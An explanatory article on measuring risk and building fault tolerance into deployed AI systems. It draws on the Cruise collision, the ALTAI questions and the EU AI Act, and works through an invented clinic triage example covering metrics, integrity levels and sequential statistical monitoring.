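# Continuous risk assessment and fault tolerance for deployed AI systems

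## What do continuous risk assessment and fault tolerance mean, and who asks for them?

Continuous risk assessment means measuring, throughout an AI system's use, how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering acceptable service, or to stop safely, when one of its parts is faulty. Both ideas are older than modern AI. They apply to it because tests before release cover only the conditions testers thought of, and a system in use encounters others, such as unfamiliar inputs, broken sensors, a replaced model, and people who want to misuse it.

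For example, on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a system, uses separate terms for the stages of such an accident. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the system's wrong outward behavior. In the Cruise car, the fault was in the software that classified collisions, the error was the stored conclusion that something had hit the car's side, and the failure was that the car moved with a person underneath. If a shop's chatbot quotes an old price,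 the fault might be an out-of-date price list, the error the old price in the text the model uses to compose its answer, and the failure the quotation the customer reads.

A fault can stay dormant for years until an unusual input triggers it, and a check can catch the resulting error before it does any harm. Designers of fault-tolerant systems assume that some faults will remain and try to keep the resulting errors from becoming failures. Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a map service fails, the car that relies on it has a fault but has not yet failed.

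*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published by the High-Level Expert Group on AI in July 2020, defines a fault-tolerant system in its glossary as one that continues to operate properly when some of its components fail. If the system's quality drops at all, it drops in proportion to the severity of the failure. This definition fits a group of ten servers, where losing one removes a tenth of the capacity, better than it fits a machine-learning model. The same glossary notes that changing a few pixels can be enough to make an image classifier fail. The definition also leaves out stopping, which is sometimes the best thing a car or a medical device can do. ALTAI covers stopping elsewhere, in questions about a "stop button" and tested fallback plans.

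An AI system can also fail when no part of it is broken. The High-Level Expert Group's glossary refers to "wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system". For example, a model may be wrong about a kind of patient absent from its training data, even though it computes exactly as its designers intended. Even if one calls the training data the fault, no diagnostic run on the hardware or the code will find it. Somebody has to keep comparing the system's outputs with the right answers, because the patients change. This is the main reason to treat risk measurement and fault tolerance as one subject.

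Article 3 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Lawmakers did not specify how to combine the two. Multiplying them, the obvious choice, gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a minor harm the same risk as a one-in-a-million chance of a harm a thousand times worse, though few hospitals would treat those as the same problem.

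### Providers, deployers, end-users and affected persons

Four roles recur in the law and in the engineering. For software that scores loan applications, the provider is the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the bank that uses it, the end-user is the loan officer who works with it, and the affected person is the applicant.

Article 3 defines provider and deployer. A company still counts as a provider if another firm developed the system for it or if it gives the system away. A bank that commissions its own scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer. Personal, non-professional use does not make anyone a deployer, so a person at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is an end-user and, if the answer is bad, an affected person. The Act also has rules for product manufacturers, importers, distributors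 and authorised representatives. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps all the roles and how an operator can move between them.

Article 3 of the Act doesn't define "end-user" or "affected person". The High-Level Expert Group is the better source for these terms. It defined the end-user as the person who ultimately uses the system, whether a consumer or a professional, in contrast to the technicians who maintain it. It called an affected person a "subject" and gave as examples someone whose benefits depend on a system's output and the general public where facial recognition is used. The Act uses "subject" for a participant in a real-world test, so "affected person" is the safer term.

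The roles matter because each person knows something the others do not. The provider knows when the model has changed, and the deployer knows what staff use it for. The affected person is often the only one who knows that an output was wrong. For example, a rejected applicant can see that the income figure belongs to somebody else. A provider that watches only its own servers will miss that kind of harm, so the High-Level Expert Group asked organisations whether end-users, subjects, workers and suppliers have a way to report risks, and whether their reports change how the organisation manages risk.

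### The expert group's questions

The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 as an independent panel, with 52 members according to the group's website for *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2019 it published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. It tried out a first list of questions on companies and other organisations in the second half of that year, conducted fifty in-depth interviews, and published the final list, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Technical robustness and safety is one of the seven requirements, and under it stands a short block with the title "General Safety". In paraphrase, the High-Level Expert Group put these questions to an organisation:

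- Did you define the risks, the risk metrics and the risk levels of the system in each specific use? Do you have a process for measuring and assessing risks continuously, and have you told end-users and subjects which risks they face or might face?
- Did you identify the threats to the system (design faults, technical faults, threats from the environment) and their possible consequences? Did you assess the risk of malicious, mistaken or inappropriate use, and define how critical the consequences of a fault or of misuse would be, for instance for people's physical safety?
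- Did you assess how far a critical system's decisions depend on stable and reliable behaviour, and set your testing requirements to match?
- Did you plan for fault tolerance, for example with a duplicated system or another system in parallel, whether AI or conventional?
- Do you have a mechanism for deciding when a change to the system merits a new review of its robustness and safety?

Because the group tied metrics to "each specific use case", a provider must assess a language model separately for each use. The same model carries different risks when it drafts marketing copy and when it summarises drug interactions. The group also put faults and misuse on a single scale of criticality. That seems right for planning, since a dangerous dose harms a patient equally whether a fault or misuse caused it, although detecting the two takes very different methods.

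The question about new reviews covers only changes to the system, though an unchanged system can also become unsafe when its surroundings change. The High-Level Expert Group wrote in its introduction to the requirement that systems should behave reliably when their operating environment changes too. But an organisation that works through the questions one by one could set up a careful procedure for software updates, answer yes, and have nothing that would prompt a new review when its customers or the season changed.

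ALTAI is voluntary. The High-Level Expert Group called it a self-assessment tool, did not guarantee that a system which passes complies with any requirements, and invited organisations to select the questions that suit their sector and add their own. It doesn't specify how often "continuously" means, what level of risk is too high, or how quickly a parallel system must take over. A company whose staff read ten chatbot transcripts every three months could truthfully answer yes to the question about continuous measurement.

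Asking open questions instead of setting limits is defensible. The group wrote for both spam filters and surgical software, and no single number could suit both. It also wanted developers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers to debate the answers together, which open questions encourage better than limits do. In footnotes, it warned that accuracy may be the wrong measure for a given application and that any performance metric is an abstraction from what the system actually does. ALTAI is therefore a good agenda for discussion, but a completed copy is weak evidence that a system is safe, because an outsider cannot tell how demanding a standard was applied to each "yes".

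### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act made some of the same ideas legally binding, but only for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an outside body to check its conformity. With some exceptions, a system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification or the evaluation of people's creditworthiness. Leaseurope alerted the leasing industry to Annex III in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) because it covers creditworthiness.

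Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider specifies, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk loan-scoring product and of a recipe app that has none of the duties of a high-risk system. *Omnibus VII* (2025), a European Commission presentation to the member states, gives customer-service chatbots, content moderation and recommender systems as examples of AI that is not high-risk. For these systems, answering the questions in ALTAI remains voluntary.

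Article 9 corresponds to the questions about risks and metrics. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate their size under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and include further risks that emerge from data on the system's use. It must then, in order of preference, remove risks by design as far as is technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

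Lawmakers went a step further than the expert group on numbers. Article 9 requires a provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider chooses beforehand to suit the system's purpose. These thresholds apply only to testing, which must take place before the system goes on the market. The article does not require a threshold that would trigger action during operation, though a sensible provider would keep its test threshold in operation and treat a breach as an alarm.

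Article 9 is also limited to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a bank gives its loan officers thirty seconds to check each score, the resulting risk is at most partly the provider's concern.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, meaning more than one component able to do or check the same job, and this "may include" backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must therefore deliver resilience but can do so without a second system, which is close to the expert group's position. Article 15 also requires providers to declare the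 system's accuracy, and the metrics for it, in the instructions for use, and to protect systems that keep learning after release against feedback loops, in which a system's own biased outputs return as inputs.

Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. They must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and where relevant the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces and other law-enforcement deployers do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, so monitoring is likely to be thinnest for some of the systems with the most serious consequences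 for individuals. The provider sets out the monitoring in a plan, in proportion to the risks. Like ALTAI, the rules set no sampling rate or minimum number of cases.

Article 9 requires the provider to use these results in its risk process. How well this works in practice depends on the provider getting data good enough to show a problem.

These articles largely don't apply to driverless cars. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that, for a group of products including vehicles and aircraft, each sector's own legislation is to set requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. In the same amending law, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU moved machinery into that group and instructed the European Commission to add matching requirements, including those on monitoring, to the machinery rules.

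### When the rules apply

None of the three articles binds anyone in practice yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, and guides written before that summer still give that date for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules by amending Article 113 of the Act in the Omnibus. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same two dates. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

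Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement did not affect, so monitoring is already compulsory on paper. But when the European Commission presented the proposal in December 2025, it explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Article 6 apply. Until then, the duties for providers of high-risk systems apply to nobody.

The Omnibus also softened the monitoring rules a little. The European Commission could previously impose a single binding template for monitoring plans. Under the amended Article 72, it must instead adopt guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council described the template as voluntary, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, two providers of similar systems may measure different things and publish figures that can't be compared. Providers of Annex III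 systems will have the guidance for three months before the duty begins, which is a short time for anyone who has to build the data collection from scratch.

The rules are more lenient still for systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, the European Parliament and Council allow it to keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives private lenders an incentive not to redesign their models. A scoring model first sold in November 2027 could grow steadily less accurate as the economy moves away from its training data and never come under Article 9, while a lender that redesigned its model to correct the same problem would have to meet all the requirements.

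### Measure, detect, contain, inform, review

AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, addresses parts of the same task in a robustness guideline with separate chapters on monitoring, on redundancy and backup plans, and on systems that continue to learn. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's report AI 800-4 is about monitoring deployed systems. Together, the expert group's questions and the three articles describe a loop. An organisation measures a risk in use, detects when it has risen by more than chance would explain, and contains the harm by switching to a fallback or stopping the system. It informs the people and authorities who need to know, as separate duties in the Act require. Then it reviews whether the system is still fit for use. A change that counts as a "substantial modification" under EU law has its own consequences. The organisation then measures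 the risk again, using any new metrics or limits from the review.

The loop runs at very different speeds in different systems. A lender may need months of repayment data before it can tell that its model has drifted, and its staff have time to discuss how to respond. A car has a fraction of a second, so its designers must choose the containing step in advance, and the car will carry it out based on its software's current estimate of its surroundings, which may be wrong. The Cruise car's containing step was to pull over. People corrected that step through the slower loop in November 2023, when Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

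## How is a risk turned into something that can be measured every day?

The expert group asked organisations for risk metrics but left them to decide what to count. A usable metric has an observable event, a denominator, a time window, a limit, and a named person who acts when the figure passes the limit. Turning a worry such as "the chatbot could hurt someone" into a metric takes a series of decisions, and a mistake in an early one is hard to spot later because the numbers still look precise.

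In an invented example, a large clinic lets patients describe their symptoms in an online chat. A triage assistant labels each conversation urgent or routine. A nurse phones patients labelled urgent at once, and the others get an ordinary appointment. A software company (the provider) built the assistant on another company's language model, and the clinic (the deployer) uses it. The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week, of which 2,000 are actually urgent. The clinic accepted the assistant based on a trial in which it missed 1% of urgent cases. This is the nominal risk, and at the clinic's volume it means 20 missed patients a week. The clinic's tolerance is one percentage point above that, so it must act when the miss rate passes 2%, or 40 patients a week.

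### From a hazard to a count

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. The clinic's main hazard is that an urgent patient waits as if the case were routine. The harm, perhaps a burst appendix, comes later and often not at all. By counting the hazard, the clinic gets more events to learn from, and sooner.

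Next the clinic lists the faults and misuses that could cause the hazard. Faults could include the model misreading an unusual description of chest pain, a software update cutting off the end of long messages, or the supplier replacing the language model. Misuses could include patients exaggerating to jump the queue, which uses up the nurses' time, or receptionists pasting in their own notes of phone calls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. The list of causes also helps the clinic decide what to check. For example, if an update might cut off long messages, the clinic should check long conversations separately.

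Then it grades severity. Khlaaf's example is a language model whose biased text disproportionately harms some groups, with a severity of "critical" and a likelihood of "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A grid of severity and likelihood helps an organisation decide which hazards need a metric, but it is too coarse for monitoring. The clinic's miss rate could double from 1% to 2% and stay in the same box.

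Each use of a language model needs its own assessment, so the clinic can't reuse the language-model company's safety figures. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

The event must be observable, and it must track the hazard. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, list properties of a good risk metric. It should measure what it is supposed to measure, give the same value for an unchanged system whoever does the measuring, and work for different types of model. A difference in its value should mean a real difference in risk, and it should improve when the system does. Complaints per week would not be a valid measure of the hazard, since a patient who gets worse may go straight to hospital without complaining. The clinic instead counts a miss when the assistant sorted a conversation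 as routine and a clinician, using the patient's later records, judges that it was urgent.

That judgement is a label, and collecting labels takes a lot of clinicians' time. If the assistant also marks 5% of routine cases as urgent, it sorts about 93,000 conversations a week as routine, and 20 of these are misses. A clinician who read 1,000 of these conversations at random would find, on average, 0.2 misses. Working backwards from hospital admissions is more efficient, but it overlooks patients who went elsewhere or recovered by luck.

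The choice of denominator can hide a problem. Twenty missed urgent cases in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.02%, and doubling the misses would raise it to only 0.04%, a change that is hard to see on a chart. An assistant that sorted every conversation as routine would miss every urgent case and still be right 98% of the time. The clinic therefore divides the number of misses by the number of urgent cases.

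A longer time window reduces noise but delays detection. On an average day the clinic has about 286 urgent conversations and three misses, and chance alone would push the daily rate above 2% on roughly one day in fourteen. Chance would push the seven-day rate above 2% less than once in 10,000 weeks. Every morning, the clinic therefore calculates the rate for the latest seven days with complete labels. If the true rate jumped to 3%, the seven-day rate would take about four days to pass 2%, plus the time needed for labeling. Repeated checking also creates extra false alarms, which sequential methods can control.

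Because the tolerance cannot be derived from statistics, clinicians should choose it, and they should do so before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. A tolerance of one percentage point means accepting up to 20 more missed patients a week before anyone has to act. The clinic also gives its clinical safety lead the authority to send all conversations to nurses without first asking the provider.

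### Expected harm and what one total hides

An organisation with several hazards may want a single figure. The usual one is expected harm:

R = Σ p(outcome) × L(outcome)

Here p is the probability of an outcome over a stated period, L is a number for how bad the outcome is, and the sum covers all the outcomes. A total is useful because a manufacturer that approves twenty small risks one at a time may never notice that they add up to a large one. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, whether risk is acceptable is judged for the product as a whole, and summing the risks is highly recommended.

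But very different systems can have the same total expected harm. Suppose we measure harm in patient delays. An assistant that delays 20 patients every week has an expected harm of 20 a week. So does an assistant that delays nobody in an ordinary week, but in one week out of 500 has a bad update that causes harm equal to 10,000 delays. A chart of the second assistant's weekly misses would probably look perfect for years.

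A total also doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 urgent patients write in a second language. If the assistant misses 1 of them and 19 of the others, both groups have a miss rate of 1%. If it misses 15 of them and 5 of the others, the total is still 20, but the miss rate is 15% for second-language patients and about 0.3% for everyone else.

The weights in L are value judgements too. A clinic that counts a death as 100 delays and one that counts it as 10,000 may rank the same two assistants in opposite orders. Piorkowski and colleagues want any summary score to show how each metric contributed to it. That helps, but setting separate limits for catastrophes and for harm to vulnerable groups would be safer still, because good results elsewhere could not offset harm in either area.

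*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems in use, defines risk as expected harm and divides the total among data, hardware and the model, each with its own maximum, or budget. Monitoring software compares the system's inputs and outputs with what it predicted, estimates which component probably caused any mismatch, and changes how the system uses that component.

In the paper's illustration, a clinician asks an AI assistant about combining two medicines, and it confidently states, without a source, that no special monitoring is needed. The monitor had assigned a 4% probability to answers of that kind, so the answer's surprise score, the negative natural logarithm of 0.04, is about 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The monitor then rates the data's risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, and finds the hardware and model within their limits. It requires two approved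 sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

With such a breakdown, the clinic could tell whether to correct its own records or call the provider. However, Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the responsible component, and human supervision enters their framework only indirectly. They support CENTRY with theorems and this example, whose numbers they made up, but they have no field data. The theorems also depend on conditions that each deployer would have to check, for instance that the interventions usually reduce risk.

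### Outcome metrics and leading metrics

Outcome metrics count harm or wrong decisions, such as injuries and missed cases, so somebody has usually been hurt by the time they change. Leading metrics count events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses, staff overriding the system, and switches to a fallback. UL 4600 calls outcome metrics "lagging", and *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) notes that the standard does not accept a monitoring scheme that relies on them alone.

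The clinic uses both kinds. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Metric | Kind | Denominator and window | Nominal level | Act when | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent cases | Outcome | Urgent conversations, 7 days | 1% (20 of 2,000) | Above 2% | Clinical safety lead |
| Missed urgent cases, second-language patients | Outcome | Urgent conversations in that group, 4 weeks | 1% (4 of 400) | Above 2% | Clinical safety lead |
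| Dangerous advice to an urgent patient | Outcome | Urgent conversations since the last model change | None | Any case | Clinical safety lead and provider |
| Routine cases marked urgent | Outcome | Routine conversations, 7 days | 5% (4,900 of 98,000) | Above 7% | Head nurse |
| Nurse moves a patient from routine to urgent | Leading | Conversations sorted as routine, 1 day | 0.3% (40 of 13,300) | Above 0.6% | Head nurse |
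| Assistant fails and a nurse takes over | Leading | All conversations, 1 day | 0.1% (14 of 14,300) | Above 0.5% | Provider's on-call engineer |

The clinic counts routine cases marked urgent because an assistant could reach a miss rate of zero by marking every case urgent, which would give the nurses too many calls to handle. UL 4600 addresses the same problem in vehicles. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting version of the standard required manufacturers to report at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that were not there.

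Leading metrics are available quickly and need no clinician's label, but they are ambiguous. Overrides may fall because the assistant has improved or because tired nurses have stopped checking it. UL 4600 therefore highly recommends comparing predictions based on leading metrics with later outcome metrics. If weeks with many overrides have no more missed cases than other weeks, the clinic should stop treating overrides as a warning.

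Monitoring an agent that acts through software tools requires tracking other events. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests tracking the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. Deliberate misuse needs its own measurement methods because it is rare and the people responsible try to hide it.

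### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 offers one established way to choose limits. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety performance indicator ties a metric and a threshold to one claim in that argument. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to respond even if nobody has been hurt.

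The clinic's safety case might include the claim that the patients in the acceptance trial were representative of the clinic's patients. If the trial included only adults, a suitable indicator is the share of conversations about children, with a threshold of 1%. If a nearby children's practice closes, that share might rise to 4%. The measured miss rate may still be 1% because the labels for the new patients have not come in yet, but the clinic already knows that its evidence no longer covers all its patients.

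For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lowering speeds, to restricting where vehicles may drive (geofencing), to grounding the whole fleet. A manufacturer may also have to change the software, the training data or the safety case.

An indicator within its threshold is weak evidence that a claim holds, because the claim can fail in a way the indicator doesn't measure. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can monitor. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by recording every loss that occurred when no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. This finds gaps only after a loss, though it should keep the same gap from surprising the organisation twice. They analyse the standard's reasoning but don't test whether fleets with such indicators have fewer accidents.

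### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets targets as failure rates. It covers equipment such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The engineers first work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, gives these bands:

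| Level | Function needed at most once a year: probability of failure when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The assistant's miss rate of 1% per urgent case would just fit into SIL 1 in the column for rare use. But the clinic relies on it for 2,000 urgent cases a week, so the hourly column applies. At that volume it misses 20 cases a week, or about 0.12 an hour, which is some 12,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The comparison is a little unfair, since each hour of the service covers about 600 conversations and many missed patients come to no harm. Still, an error rate that sounds respectable for a language model is far from what engineers expect of a safety function.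 If the clinic wants that kind of reliability, it has to come from the assistant, nurses and follow-up calls together.

### Can a learned model have a failure rate?

Khlaaf objects to applying hardware methods to AI. Electronic parts fail at random as they age or come under stress, so engineers can measure an average time between failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. Measuring them as if they were random wouldn't reveal that cause.

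For ordinary software, engineers deal with this by using more rigorous development methods at higher integrity levels. Khlaaf argues that this doesn't work well for machine learning either, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, agree that methods based on design documents or code are poorly suited to learned components. They propose modelling these components' failures as probabilities within a wider analysis of causes, and updating the analysis when live data move away from the training data.

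Pai (2025) answers the objection in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A fixed model always gives the same response to the same input, but the inputs it receives are partly random. Its failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. If the clinic's assistant always misreads a certain description of a stroke, its miss rate depends on how often patients use that description.

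Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Under the safety assessment, the system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. A neural network examines twelve camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives a maximum miss rate of 12.4% per image. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, at which the system would fail to confirm a sign about 5 times in 100,000.

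Pai concedes that successive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose the network misses 10% of images because one sign in ten is dirty and it misses each dirty sign in all twelve images. The network meets the requirement for single images, but the system loses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Pai responds that independence is assumed only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. This works if engineers count lost signs as well as missed images.

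A learned model can have a failure rate, but only for a particular stream of inputs. Pai accepts that drift can change this rate, so it must still be measured after release. Khlaaf's point holds in a narrower form, because the rate measures only how often the system fails and somebody still has to find out why.

### The rule of three

Some events are so serious that the clinic hopes never to see one, such as the assistant telling a patient who is having a heart attack to go for a run. Even if n urgent conversations contain no such advice, its true rate p may still be above zero. If the conversations are independent, the probability of no event in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

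To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the clinic therefore needs about 30,000 labelled urgent cases without an event. One event raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the clinic would then need about 47,000 cases. Pai reaches a similar number, 26,393 independent samples, for the much less demanding task of estimating a miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points. That calculation allows for any rate and uses 99.9% confidence, while the rule of three applies only to a record with no events.

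The same rule works for hours of operation. Showing that a device has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, takes 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years on a single device. For SIL 4, it takes 34,000 years. Testing alone can't establish such rates, which helps explain why engineers put so much weight on how carefully developers built the software.

The weakest assumption is again that the cases are independent. Thirty thousand conversations that mostly describe the same few complaints provide little evidence about rare ones. The cases must also come from the system now in use. At 2,000 urgent conversations a week, the clinic needs fifteen weeks to collect 30,000, even if clinicians label every one. If the supplier replaces the language model in week ten, the clinic has to start collecting again.

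## How can rising risk be detected without constant false alarms?

Once the clinic has a metric and a limit, it needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Staff will soon ignore a monitor that raises one after every bad day, but holding off until the evidence is near-certain leaves urgent patients waiting. Statisticians usually fix an acceptable false alarm rate, then look for the method with the shortest detection delay, which is the time from when risk becomes excessive to when the alarm is raised.

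### Drift and harm

A monitor that watches only inputs avoids the work of collecting labels. It could compare this week's conversations with those in the acceptance trial and raise an alarm when they differ. Such a difference is one form of drift, a term that also covers changes in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Much drift is harmless, so this monitor could raise false alarms. For example, a flu outbreak might double the share of conversations about fever, but if the assistant sorts fever cases well, its miss rate could even fall.

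*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) shows that the size of a drift in a model's inputs can be a poor guide to its effect on errors. A model trained on Californian survey data predicted incomes in other parts of the United States. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, so an alarm based on the size of the drift would have responded similarly in both places. But the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

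People can also misjudge which drift matters. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. They considered displacing the digit arguably the mildest distortion, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the network's accuracy.

Error can also rise when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new virus starts like an ordinary cold but needs urgent treatment. Patients would write the same sentences as before, but the right answer to some of them would have changed. Monitoring inputs alone cannot detect that change. To tell harmful drift from harmless drift, somebody has to check at least some outputs against the correct answers.

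### Why daily testing raises false alarms

Suppose the clinic has its labels and runs an ordinary significance test on them. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the clinic chooses the sample size beforehand and tests only once. If it tests fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Testing the accumulated data each day raises the chance more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but a false alarm is still certain eventually if the testing never stops.

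Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard lower bound on an average, set to be wrong 10% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but quickly passed 10% when they recalculated it as data came in.

One fix is to divide the error budget among the tests, giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i², so that the total never exceeds the budget however many tests are run. With a total budget of 5% and one test a day, the test on day 100 would need a significance level of about 3 in a million. That is needlessly strict, because nearly all the data available on day 100 were already available on day 99.

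A better repair is an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every moment at once. For a risk R, it is a series of lower bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, with

P(Lₜ ≤ R for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the error budget. An ordinary bound makes this promise for a single t that the user chose in advance. With an anytime-valid bound, the clinic can look every minute and stop whenever it likes. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use the statisticians' term "confidence sequence" for a series of such intervals and trace the idea to 1967.

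Being able to check the data at any time requires a wider interval. For data with normally distributed noise, a formula that Shekhar and Ramdas quote gives a 95% interval about 2.1 times as wide as the ordinary one after 1,000 measurements, and 2.2 times as wide after a million. That seems a reasonable trade-off.

### Supervised risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas turned these bounds into an alarm rule that later authors call supervised risk monitoring, because it relies on true labels. The rule compares the running risk, the average risk since deployment began, with the nominal risk R₀ from the acceptance trial. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the rule puts a bound on each.

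1. Before release, the clinic measures the error rate on a labelled sample and adds a correction w₀. The result is an upper bound U₀, which lies below the true nominal risk with probability at most δ_S.
2. During use, it averages the errors on all cases labelled so far and subtracts a correction wₜ. The result is an anytime-valid lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, with error budget δ_T.
3. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

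A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds fails. Suppose the running risk R̄ₜ has never exceeded R₀ + ε. If both bounds hold, then Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U₀ + ε, so there is no alarm. The probability that either bound fails is at most δ_S + δ_T. If δ_S and δ_T are each 2.5%, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume very little about the drift, which can be sudden or gradual and can affect inputs, correct answers or both. Their method does require independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for a missed patient and 0 otherwise. The labelled cases must also be representative. If the clinic labels only the conversations that led to complaints, the bound will apply only to conversations of that kind.

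### What a one-point tolerance demands

The simplest correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1:

w₀ = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For δ = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 labelled cases and 0.9 points with 20,000. If the clinic's acceptance trial, with its 1% miss rate, covered 1,000 urgent cases, U₀ is 4.9%, and adding the one-point tolerance puts the alarm line at 5.9%. The assistant could then miss 117 patients a week, nearly three times the 40 the clinic decided to tolerate, without triggering an alarm under this rule, even if the clinic knew the running risk exactly.

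The correction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so more data reduce it slowly. To reduce it to a tenth of a point, the clinic would need 1.5 million labelled urgent cases, more than it sees in 14 years.

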